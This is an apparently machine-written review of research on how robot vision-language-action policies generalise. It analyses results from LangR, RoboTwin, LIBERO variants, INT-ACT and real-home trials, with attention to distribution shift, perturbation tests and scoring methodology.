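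Moving three objects after training on one or two tests a number outside the training range, and LLaRP scored 47%. Szot and colleagues then generated 10,000 episodes of the three-object task and continued training on them, and LLaRP became nearly perfect. The policy was therefore well able to learn the task, and the original 47% reflected unfamiliarity. GigaBrain-0.7's results on its H01 humanoid could not separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because they compared mostly different tasks. "All the apples" changes something that never varied in training, where instructions always told the robot how many objects to find, and no policy in the table got beyond 2%.

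### LangR and ALFRED in 2026

Researchers now call this benchmark LangR, and much smaller models do better on it. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 10,000 successful runs, collected by running one of Szot and colleagues' policies on the training tasks. The model writes out its reasoning before each step and averaged 65%. Adding a verifier, a second copy of the model trained to judge 16 candidate actions at every step, raised the average to 71%. A verifier without that training brought no improvement.

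LLaRP's policy hasn't changed, but its average in this comparison is 46% because Singhi and colleagues use eight of the categories and omit the one about furniture positions, on which LLaRP scored 8%. The average depends on which kinds of novelty are included, so the scores for individual categories are more informative. Scores rose from 0% to 34% for "all the apples" and from 26% to 62% for objects described by appearance, but only from 39% to 48% for conditional instructions.

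Some of this progress may come from the newer models' prior training. OpenAI's o3 generated both the reasoning used to train the policy and the mistakes the verifier was trained to detect. It generated both from training tasks, which formally preserves the train-test split. But the underlying vision-language model was released in 2025, after the benchmark was published, so its web data could have included LangR's test instructions.

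Singhi and colleagues also tested on ALFRED, an older benchmark of household tasks. Its original split includes tests in seen rooms, which also appear in training but with the objects arranged differently, and in unseen rooms, which do not appear in training. Testing in seen rooms is close to testing on new seeds. Both kinds of room have the same types of task, so if the rooms are about equally hard, the difference between the two scores estimates how much an unfamiliar room lowers the score.

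EB-ALFRED, the newer version that Singhi and colleagues used, groups tasks by the kind of instruction instead. Their agents work only in rooms they have not seen, so there is no seen-room score to compare against. The verifier raised the average success rate from 44% to 49%. It helped most on long tasks, where the rate rose from 22% to 34%, but on instructions that describe an object's appearance the rate fell from 48% to 41%. Each category has 50 instructions, so that fall amounts to three or four tasks and could easily be due to chance. For comparison, an off-the-shelf model with 72 billion parameters and no training on ALFRED scored 30%.

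### Domain randomization and its limits

Generators can produce training data as well as tests. If every training scene has the same white background, a policy may come to depend on it, because nothing in training penalizes that. Domain randomization varies such settings at random during training, so the background no longer helps predict the right movement and the policy has to rely on information that does, such as the object's position.

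*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator for 50 tabletop tasks that a robot performs with two arms. A language model writes a program for each task, the simulator runs it ten times, and a vision-language model examines the failures so that the program can be repaired. The finished programs supply demonstrations without a human operator. The generator draws on 731 objects and varies clutter, surface textures, lighting, table height and the wording of the instruction, but not the camera's position. The team produced 20,000 texture images and kept 11,000 after human screening.

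Chen and colleagues report that a VLA trained only on this synthetic data achieved a 228% relative gain over a baseline with ten real demonstrations. A relative gain looks larger when the baseline is low. If the baseline had succeeded 10% of the time, for instance, the new rate would be 33%.

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, uses the technique for balance. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the lowest layer of the robot's software is System 0, a network of ten million parameters that turns joint readings into motor commands 1,000 times a second. It learned entirely in simulation to follow over 1,000 hours of human motion, using more than 200,000 parallel environments with "extensive domain randomization". System 0 takes no camera images, so the randomized factors are presumably physical ones such as friction and load, but Figure does not list them. The company's main example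 is a four-minute run in which the robot empties and reloads a dishwasher. The run shows that a controller trained in simulation can work on a real robot, but without success rates it doesn't show how reliably.

Supporters of domain randomization sometimes make the stronger argument that reality becomes one more sample if the simulated scenes vary widely enough. Let $g(z)$ be the scene that the generator builds from factor values $z$. If some setting $z^*$ makes $g(z^*)$ look and behave like the real kitchen, as far as the policy can tell, and $p(z^*) > 0$, then the real kitchen lies inside the training support. The argument is appealing because no single simulated scene has to look realistic, as long as the range of scenes includes reality.

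The argument fails when no such $z^*$ exists. A generator that never moves the camera cannot produce a kitchen seen from a different angle, however much it varies the lighting. Errors in the simulated physics have the same effect. If every simulated towel folds like cardboard, generating more of them will not produce one that folds like a real towel. Some conditions are left out deliberately. In RoboTwin, Chen and colleagues exclude distractors that resemble the target in appearance or meaning, because these might confuse the policy. The simulator therefore never produces a target can beside a similar one, though real shelves often hold both.

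A suitable $z^*$ can also exist but be too rare in training to help. Suppose the conditions in a real kitchen take up a tenth of the range of each of six independent factors. Then only one training scene in a million matches the kitchen on all six. The policy has to combine what it learned about each factor separately, which works only if the factors don't interact much.

Widening the ranges makes such scenes even rarer, and it can harm the policy directly. If cartons that look identical weigh anywhere from 50 grams to two kilograms, a policy that cannot sense weight must use one grip for all of them, which will crush some of the light ones or drop some of the heavy ones. With a narrower range, it could learn a grip that suits the cartons it will actually handle.

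### RoboTwin: clean training and randomized tests

RoboTwin provides both clean and randomized scenes, so researchers can measure how much the choice of training data affects a test score. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) includes results for both. When models train on data from the same distributions as the tests, the randomized scenes are hardly more difficult than the clean ones, as expected from the analysis of new seeds. StarVLA, which had no large-scale robot pretraining, scored 85.7% on clean scenes and 87.3% on randomized ones.

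Clean scenes have a white background, default lighting, no clutter and a fixed table height. When the models are fine-tuned only on these scenes, each factor has a single value in training, so any change to it falls outside the training range.

| Model, fine-tuned on clean scenes only | Clean | New background | New lighting | Clutter | New table height | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | 58.1% | 27.1% | 50.9% | 24.2% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
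| Qwen-RobotManip without robot pretraining | 71.6% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 63.6% | 22.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 57.9% | 67.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen-RobotManip with recent history as input | 84.7% | 82.4% | 84.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% | 69.4% |

StarVLA's 10.6% and its earlier 87.3% are scores on the same kind of randomized scene, and the main difference is whether its training data included such scenes. The Qwen team describe a collapse from 85.7% to 10.6%, but the 85.7% comes from the in-distribution arrangement, where the training data was different. With the training data held constant, the score falls from 58.1% to 10.6%, which is still a severe drop.

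The scores in the last column are roughly what we would expect from the separate losses. π0.5, an earlier model from the developers of π0.7, keeps 92%, 95%, 79% and 92% of its clean score under the four individual changes. Multiplying these shares gives an expected score of about 46% with all four changes, close to the measured 47.9%. The same calculation for the Qwen model in the last row gives 68%, and its measured score is 69.4%. In these two cases the factors seem to act more or less independently, which is encouraging for domain randomization. However, a policy can look fairly robust to each change alone and still lose a third of its performance when they occur together.

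What counts as unfamiliar again depends on the stage of training. One version of Qwen-RobotManip was fine-tuned with a white background but did slightly better with random backgrounds (74.6%) than with the white one (73.2%). The Qwen team says this is probably because the real rooms in the model's pretraining data look more like the random backgrounds.

By November 2026 the scores were higher. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on 50,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, and another on a mixture of such video and robot data. After fine-tuning on clean scenes, the first model scored 92.08% on clean tests and 68.88% on randomized tests, while the second scored 92.70% and 84.60%. The clean scores alone don't show the gap on randomized tests. The second model is designed to take a picture of the desired outcome as well as an instruction,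 so its 84.60% isn't directly comparable with the Qwen model's 69.4%. Before any fine-tuning on RoboTwin, the second model succeeded 13.94% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also varied the amount of human video used in pretraining while keeping fine-tuning fixed at 50 clean demonstrations per task. They ran 2,500 rollouts in each test setting. In one version of their model, adding video barely changed the score on the in-distribution test with clean scenes, which stayed between 87.4% and 89.0%. But the score on fully randomized scenes rose from 7.7% with no human video to 21.5% with 100 hours and 42.9% with 50,000 hours.

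Ma and colleagues saved the model at several points during training and reported the best version separately for each test setting. Because they used the randomized scenes to choose the model, those scenes were not fully held out, and the clean and randomized scores in a pair may come from different versions. Selecting versions this way probably raises the absolute scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain an increase from 7.7% to 42.9%, since they selected every model in the same way.

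The Qwen team also held out wording in its RoboTwin-IF test, which draws its instructions from templates that the training demonstrations did not use. The test places several usable objects on the table and varies which of them the instruction refers to. After fine-tuning on clean scenes, Qwen-RobotManip averaged 72.2%, π0.5 49.6% and StarVLA 29.4%.

Two of those scores are no better than chance. In one task the robot must either press a stapler or move it onto a colored pad, and StarVLA scored 49%, about what it would get by always doing the same one. In another it must lift one named object out of four, and StarVLA's 11% is below the 25% that a robot with a perfect grip would get by picking at random. These failures suggest that the policy is hardly using the instruction, cannot grip the object, or both, and they have little to do with the new templates themselves. The shift is also mild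 if the same process produced both the seen and unseen templates, because new phrasings from one source are like new seeds for a scene.

### Tests built after the model

Most of these methods require researchers to know what was in the training data. Outsiders don't know this for the largest commercial language models, so their only hold-out is often a test newer than the training data. In two papers from October 2026, such models control simulated robots in recently built environments.

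Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Playground*, assembled 410 environments that combine reasoning with physical work and selected 100 for a standard test. Each of the 100 tasks has four starting conditions, giving 400 cases. The models write and run their own control programs. On the first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 13.80% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 29.22%, with the five groups of tasks weighted equally. A second attempt raised these rates to 19.94% and 35.85%.

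Many of the problems in these new environments are well known, including Rubik's cubes and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves rings between pegs under strict rules. The web has many explanations of both, so the models had surely learned the solutions in words, but they still had to work out how to carry them out with a particular arm. With two attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 50% of the standard Hanoi cases and 9.38% of those with a dexterous hand, and it never solved a Rubik's cube. The tasks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with a model that knows how to solve the puzzles and has trouble controlling the robot.

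The four conditions also add little novelty. For the Rubik's cubes, the interlocking wooden puzzles and the household tasks other than shelving books, only the lighting changes, by factors of 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15. All four values would fall well inside the example generator's range of 0.5 to 1.5. Even so, with two attempts per condition, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 tasks in at least one condition but only nine in all four. Changes in other task groups, such as the stiffness of a launcher's spring, may explain some of this gap, but much of it is probably inconsistency between runs.

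The low scores are also only weak evidence that the models cannot handle unfamiliar situations. Chen, Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-6 Astra's 645 scored failures and found that 574 involved rules or thresholds that the environment had not fully disclosed, such as how much contact a puzzle piece may have with its surroundings. A person could fail for the same reason. The researchers kept these failures in the scores and say that isolating the model's own limitations would require tests with complete rules.

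Frontier models did much better on RoboColiseum, a benchmark with more ordinary tasks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, using shared software that turns a model's chosen gripper positions into joint movements. Scores include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.35 out of 100 on following instructions, such as picking up a block of a given color. Claude Opus 5.5 led on spatial reasoning with 82.50, compared with 47.29 for the VLA GigaBrain-0.7. On general manipulation, GigaBrain-0.7 scored 63.20 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.70. All four language models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim.

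Huang and colleagues also changed the conditions of the instruction-following tasks. Moving the camera lowered the four models' scores by 10 to 20 points. Damaged or missing images lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 77 points but Claude Opus 5.5's by only 20. Each model ran each case once, so small differences between models are unreliable, but a 57-point gap is hard to attribute to luck.

To tell whether any of these tests were held out by time, a reader needs to know when the model's training data ended and when the test became public. A version label in Embodied Playground's protocol is dated 9 October 2026. Huang and colleagues cite tests of GPT-6 Astra from September, so the model existed before this version of the protocol, but the environments may be older. For RoboColiseum, Huang and colleagues give neither the benchmark's release date nor any model's training cutoff, so readers can't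 tell whether some of its scenes were already online when the models were trained.

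## Perturbation tests: changing one thing in a familiar task

A perturbation test takes a task that a policy already does well, changes one thing about it, and measures the effect on the success rate. The robot and the success criterion stay the same, so researchers can attribute a drop in success to the change, provided the task remains equally doable. Most of these tests modify LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 on which VLA developers routinely report scores.

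### LIBERO's standard test

In its usual form, LIBERO has 40 tasks for one simulated arm, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot puts a bowl identified by its location, such as the black bowl next to the cookie box, on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts a named grocery item, such as alphabet soup, in a basket. In the Goal suite, it does different tasks with the same furniture and objects, such as opening the cabinet's middle drawer or putting the wine bottle on the rack. The Long suite consists mostly of two-step chores, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it. LIBERO also supplies demonstrations, and developers usually fine-tune their models on them before testing.

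The demonstrations and the test cover the same 40 tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write a task as

$$\tau = (\ell, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}, p_0, G)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{O}$ the objects, $\mathcal{E}$ the surroundings, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states and $G$ the check for success. Only $p_0$ differs between training and the standard test, and it differs very little:

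$$d_{\text{TV}}(p_0, p_0') \le \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \ll 1$$

The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In practice, the objects' starting positions change so little that a person can hardly see the difference. This is close to testing on new random seeds, and a policy can still do well by replaying the movement that worked in each training scene.

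The demonstrations do little to discourage the shortcut. *LIBERO-X*, a benchmark paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented at the RSS robotics conference in 2026, points out that LIBERO averages only 2.6 tasks per scene and that demonstrations of the same task follow nearly the same path.

### Relevant and irrelevant changes

How to interpret a test result depends on whether the change was relevant to the task. If a robot is told to pick up soup, new wallpaper shouldn't affect how it acts, but moving the soup or asking for butter instead should.

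| Change | The robot behaves as before | The robot behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (new wallpaper, a synonym) | It is robust to the change, or doesn't use that input at all | It is brittle |
| Relevant (the soup has moved, the request is for butter) | It ignores the input that changed | It uses the input, well or badly |

A policy can pass a rewording test either because it understands synonyms or because it never uses the instruction. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask for something else in the same scene, such as the butter instead of the soup. They also have to watch the robot, because the success rate doesn't show why it failed. If the robot delivers the soup, it ignored the new request. If it fumbles the butter, it followed the request but gripped badly. The π0.7 paper applies the same logic to real robots by asking for the reverse of familiar tasks.

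### New positions do more damage than new colors

Zhou and colleagues changed LIBERO's objects, starting positions, instructions and environments. They changed the instructions in two ways, by rewording the request and by asking for a different task. The table gives average success rates for π0 and its successor π0.5 in one suite, with 50 rollouts per task.

| Model | Original | Object's look or size | Object positions | Rewording | Different task | New environment |
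|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 98% | 94% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 98% | 17% | 96% | 1% | 73% |

The paper's headline result is that accuracy falls from above 90% to 0.0%. This happens in two columns, positions and tasks, and OpenVLA's results have the same zeros. These models barely reacted to new colors or synonyms, so the headline figure is not a score across all the changes.

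Success also depended on how far objects were moved. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to 0.4 units. π0.5 averaged 38% on the Goal suite with objects moved, but that average is a poor guide to individual tasks. It put the cream cheese in the bowl 98% of the time and the wine bottle on the rack 88% of the time, but it never managed to open the middle drawer, push the plate or put the bowl on the stove.

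In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven factors. In the table below, OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a later recipe, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as compressed text-like symbols.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Language | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
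| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

Fei and colleagues summarize this as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera and starting pose. Of the six models that began above 90%, only π0 fell that far on both. Some of the camera changes are also larger than "modest" suggests. Some test scenes shift the camera by only a few degrees, but others double its distance or move it up to 75 degrees around the scene.

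This pattern is consistent with a policy that replays practiced movements. Those movements still work with a new tablecloth but end in the wrong place from a different starting pose. In ★-Gen's terms, the behavioral changes hurt performance more than the visual ones, except for camera changes, which can hurt because a policy can come to rely on a fixed view. The layout column mixes behavioral and visual changes. When Fei and colleagues separated them, several models lost little from extra objects on the table but a lot from a moved target.

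Some of the apparent robustness comes from an input that the test did not change. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that views the whole scene, but OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera. Its success rate under camera changes was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The wrist view also helps explain the good results under new lighting. When the researchers blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time, but when they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero.

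The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* adds a small test in which a real robot arm picks up cookies. The arm's success rate fell from 66.7% to between 26.7% and 46.7%, depending on which factor was changed. These percentages are consistent with about 15 attempts per factor, so the overall fall is more believable than the ranking of the factors.

### Ignored instructions

Rewording the instructions reduced performance surprisingly little in both studies, so both teams checked whether the policies were using the words at all. Zhou and colleagues replaced the request for salad dressing with a meaningless string such as "xxx", and the robot still put the dressing in the basket. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup. The arm followed nearly the same path even after they removed the target object.

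Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. They then changed the instruction to name a different item in the same scene, and changed the success check to match. Success dropped nearly to zero because, as the recordings show, the robot still did what it had done in training. When asked for butter, it delivered the alphabet soup. This result belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table, where behavior stays the same after a relevant change.

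The training data explains how this can happen. If every scene $o$ in a suite comes with one instruction, then $\ell = f(o)$ for some function $f$, and a policy that uses both inputs can fit the demonstrations no better than one that uses only the picture:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, f(o)) = \pi'(a \mid o)$$

Nothing in the fine-tuning data then penalizes a policy for ignoring the words.

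But Fei and colleagues go too far when they say that models tend to ignore instructions completely. On the version of their benchmark they released, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% with reworded instructions on the Object suite and only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where the objects in view don't reveal which task the person wants. A policy that ignored language everywhere could not lose so much from rewording. (The number is hard to square with another of their findings, that an empty instruction did significant damage only on the Long suite.)

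*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports similar evidence from adding irrelevant clauses to the original request. One added clause reduced success to nearly zero for OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, while five other models kept at least 60% of their normal rate. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its rate when the team paraphrased the request, made it vague or inserted typing errors. The words therefore affect what this policy does, but not reliably in the way the speaker intends. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that fine-tuning on scenes that already reveal the task can produce a policy that doesn't use the instruction to choose between objects.

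### Reaching for the right object and failing to grip it

Success rates also combine two abilities, choosing the right object and handling it. To measure these separately, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulated test called INT-ACT, described in *From Intention to Execution*. Its 50 tasks are based on Bridge V2, a public robot dataset, and vary the objects, the language and the clutter. Each policy gets 24 rollouts per task, repeated with three random seeds. Besides success, the test records whether the gripper ever closes on the correct object or comes within a small radius of it. Fang and colleagues call the last measure intention.

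| Policy | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, robot pretraining plus Bridge V2 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, Bridge V2 as its only robot data | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base, not built on a vision-language model | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Policies built on vision-language models usually went to the right place but then often failed. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models give these policies a general sense of what to do, but that the policies don't reliably turn it into the right movements in unfamiliar conditions.

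Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap between intention and success. On the original tasks, the first π0 policy already had an intention rate of 99.0% and a success rate of 47.6%. Its success rate rose slightly, to 49.3%, when the source object (the one the robot must pick up) was one that Bridge V2 doesn't contain. All the policies tended to grip a cola can, which is absent from Bridge V2, more often than a carrot, which is common there. How easy an object is to hold evidently mattered more than whether the fine-tuning data included it. The intention measure is also lenient, since it counts a gripper that merely passes near the object.

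Changing only the object's destination gives a cleaner sign of brittleness. Putting a carrot on a keyboard instead of a plate doesn't change how to pick up the carrot, yet such changes shifted the rate of successful grasps by up to 40 percentage points. A planner model that calls a fixed grasping skill wouldn't have this problem, because the skill never receives the destination.

The INT-ACT policies did react to changes in language, mostly by performing worse. Less common verbs cut SpatialVLA's intention rate from 100% to 52.1%. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions, new verbs no longer affected where it reached but still lowered its success rate from 56.6% to 45.1%. The policies mostly coped when the instruction described the carrot as a rabbit's favorite vegetable, or when a toy rabbit was on the table, but with both changes together some of them began to go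 for the wrong object. Fang and colleagues also asked PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, simple questions about the scenes before it had any robot training. It answered fairly well, so some of the knowledge was present before robot training but didn't carry over to the robot's behavior.

### Several changes at once

Real rooms differ from a training scene in more than one way, and losses can compound. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of six factors. It succeeded 85.75% of the time with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If each change removed its own share of the successes independently, about 51% would remain with both:

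$$97.1\% \times \frac{85.75}{97.1} \times \frac{57.3}{97.1} \approx 50.6\%$$

The measured rate was 37.7%. The rates for the other pairs were also below the estimates that assume independent effects, and in Fei and colleagues' own test the interaction was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs. By contrast, π0.5 and a Qwen model on RoboTwin lost about as much from four changes together as the separate losses predicted. The two results involve different models and different changes, but together they show that the effects of changes can't be assumed to be independent without measuring them.

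LIBERO-X adds changes cumulatively over five levels: small shifts of the objects, then larger shifts, then rearranged scenes, then new colors, textures and objects, and finally reworded instructions. Wang and colleagues also recorded 2,520 new training demonstrations by hand, covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes, and fine-tuned five models on them.

| Level | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
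|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 43.3% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 32.9% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 18.7% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 24.1% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

Rearranging the scene lowered success rates the most, by an average of 12.7 points. Wang and colleagues call the 3.26-point drop from the last step, rewording the instruction, modest, but the average success rate was only about 11.5% before that step, so rewording removed more than a quarter of the remaining successes. The drop reflects the policies' need for the instruction, since the training data had an average of six tasks per scene. Objects that were not in the training data were harder still. π0.5 succeeded 7.2% of the time on the level 4 tasks that involve them.

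The scores are low even at level 1, which closely resembles the training data. Part of the difficulty doesn't come from novelty, since there are only about four demonstrations per task and the time limit is 1.1 times the average human time. The drop in scores across levels is therefore better evidence about generalization than the scores themselves.

LIBERO-Gen instead divides its tests by how they relate to training: in-distribution, compositional and from a different domain. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduced it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and reports that π0.5 performed best. π0.5 scored 64.0% on compositional tests of spatial arrangement but 21.2% on compositional tests of the task, which agrees with the older finding that it handles moved objects better than changed requests. Chen, Li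 and colleagues also list VLA-Arena, an open-source framework for benchmarking VLAs, among the structured robustness tests that preceded theirs.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

The drop in score from standard LIBERO to the perturbed tasks in LIBERO-Plus has shrunk from more than 25 points to about five. OpenVLA scored 15.6% overall on the released benchmark, and the best of the ready-made models in the original paper, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%. In November 2026, *ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.70% for a robot policy built on a video-generation model, which scored 98.95% on standard LIBERO.

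How well the 93.70% measures performance in unfamiliar conditions depends on whether the fine-tuning data included the training set that comes with LIBERO-Plus. The controlled experiments in the same report are more informative. Han and colleagues kept the demonstrations and the total amount of training fixed, but devoted the first tenth of training to predicting video of the target tasks before the policy learned to act. This raised the LIBERO-Plus score by 17.55 to 19.16 points. Because the demonstrations were the same, extra coverage of the perturbations can't explain the gain.

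LIBERO-MOR reports less favorable results for the models it covers. Chen, Li and colleagues used 22 perturbations, each at three strengths. They also disturbed parts of the system that earlier LIBERO tests had mostly left alone, by adding errors to the robot's joint readings, delaying its commands and dropping some of them. Each model completed 13,200 perturbed rollouts and 200 normal ones.

| Model | Normal | Perturbed | Share kept |
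|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

Covering part of the image lowered success rates the most, to a third of normal on average. Delayed commands hurt every model, and longer delays hurt more. Other weaknesses varied by model. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. When the test withheld all readings of the arm's position, TBD-VLA kept 0.5% and π0.5 was stable.

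TBD-VLA stayed at about 68% under motion blur at all three strengths. Five models likewise kept roughly 60–73% with added clauses in the instruction, whether there was one clause or three. A loss of about a third that doesn't grow with the perturbation may mean that even the mildest setting passes some threshold, or that something else about the perturbed rollouts lowers success. Running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero would settle this. Until someone does, the differences between models and between strengths are safer to use than the overall loss.

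Newer models have thus closed most of the gap on the test that has been public longest and comes with its own training data. Han and colleagues tested their system on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus, another simulated benchmark and real-robot tasks, but not on LIBERO-X or LIBERO-MOR, so a direct comparison isn't available.

### Are the tests fair to the models?

One complaint is that the studies fault models for being narrow when developers had fine-tuned them on only a few narrow demonstrations. Wang and colleagues agree with much of this. They argue that a policy can't generalize well if its fine-tuning data lacks variety, so they collected their own data. Performance still fell steeply from level to level, which counts against the idea that LIBERO's demonstrations are the whole problem, although they used only four demonstrations per task. Zhou and colleagues dispute the use of standard LIBERO scores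 as evidence of ability, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the fault lies with the model or the data. But their results don't show that VLAs as a class only memorize.

The perturbations can also make a task harder or less clear for anyone. One LIBERO-Plus rewrite turns a request to push a plate to the front of the stove into an order to "propel the flat surface used for holding food", which many people would need a moment to understand. In LIBERO-MOR, the strongest form of vagueness removes 92% of the words that identify an object by its attributes or location, but success still requires the original object. If two bowls fit the remaining description, even someone who understood the instruction perfectly would have to guess. Chen, Li and colleagues say that they deliberately keep the goal fixed while reducing the information, so that the test measures how much a policy depends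 on that information. This is reasonable to measure, but the resulting failures aren't evidence of poor understanding.

Zhou and colleagues took the precaution of keeping new positions physically feasible and building their changed tasks from actions and objects in the training set. Fei and colleagues, however, made their benchmark harder by dropping tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve. This reduced 14,000 candidates to 10,030 and prevented scores from bunching near 100%, but a LIBERO-Plus total is therefore not the success rate on a random sample of changes.

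Training on a perturbation is a good way to find out whether it made the task too hard, as it was for LLaRP and its three objects. Fei and colleagues took a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on all four suites together and trained it on over 20,000 recordings that covered most of their factors. After this training, the model's success rate with the camera moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The moved-camera tasks were therefore doable, and most of the earlier failures came from unfamiliarity.

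The same experiment best illustrates the third objection, that training on the listed changes makes the test in-distribution. To separate the training data from the test, Fei and colleagues chose textures that don't appear in the test, different settings for the image noise, and camera angles that differ from the test angles by five degrees. These measures rule out exact copies, but the test conditions are still familiar, because a policy trained from many viewpoints only has to interpolate across five degrees. Fei and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "unseen environmental variations", but only the individual scenes were unseen, since the policy had trained on the same kinds of variation.

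### Changes that are not on the list

A perturbation test gives stronger evidence when a policy fails than when it passes. If a policy that succeeds 97% of the time fails when someone moves the soup, then the 97% was not evidence that it can find soup, and further testing won't change that. A pass supports only the claim that the policy tolerates the kinds and sizes of change tested, on the tasks tested.

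The per-factor results suggest that robustness is not a general trait. A policy that handles nine kinds of change may still fail on a tenth, which limits what passing these tests can support. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 92.5% on new backgrounds but only 16.8% with a moved camera. Testing only backgrounds would have missed its sensitivity to camera position.

The extra training data for LIBERO-Plus comes close to a direct experiment on this question, because it left out one of the seven factors, the arm's starting pose. Training on the other six raised success under camera changes by 37.2 points and under image noise by 10.7. Success under changes to the starting pose rose by 8.6 points, to only 30.3%. Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus data and tested it on LIBERO-X, where it scored 0.9% at the easiest level. They attribute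 this to the lack of variety in the recorded movements, which LIBERO-Plus reuses from LIBERO. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the other models in their table were trained on demonstrations made for LIBERO-X. But a robot brought into a home is in the same position as the fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, because the changes it trained on were chosen without reference to that home.

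## Trials on real robots in unfamiliar places

Testing a robot in an unfamiliar home changes the camera's view, the lighting, the floor and the furniture all at once. Unlike in a perturbation test, researchers can't tell which change caused a failure, but they learn how well a policy works under changes they didn't specify in advance. They still influence the result by choosing the building, the chores and the objects, and by deciding what counts as success.

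### How a trial is run

A team first needs places that are absent from the training data. If it picks them itself, it may favor homes that suit the robot, for example because a humanoid has to fit through the doors. Drawing addresses at random from a longer list would reduce this problem. The team also decides whether the robot handles objects already in the home or ones the testers bring. Testers can more easily check their own objects against the training data, but a household's belongings are closer to what a deployed robot would handle.

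After each rollout a person resets the scene, and small differences in how they do it can affect the result. For example, laying a towel flat with one corner toward the robot completes part of the task for it. If the trial compares two policies, the tester shouldn't know which one runs next, because they might unintentionally give their favorite a tidier start. Some teams also let a person talk the robot through the task, while others count a rollout as failed once anyone steps in.

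The scoring rule can change the headline figure more than any of this. Suppose a chore involves $n$ objects and the robot handles each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. A rule that gives credit for each object yields an average score of $p$, while a rule that requires the whole chore yields

$$P(\text{chore complete}) = p^n$$

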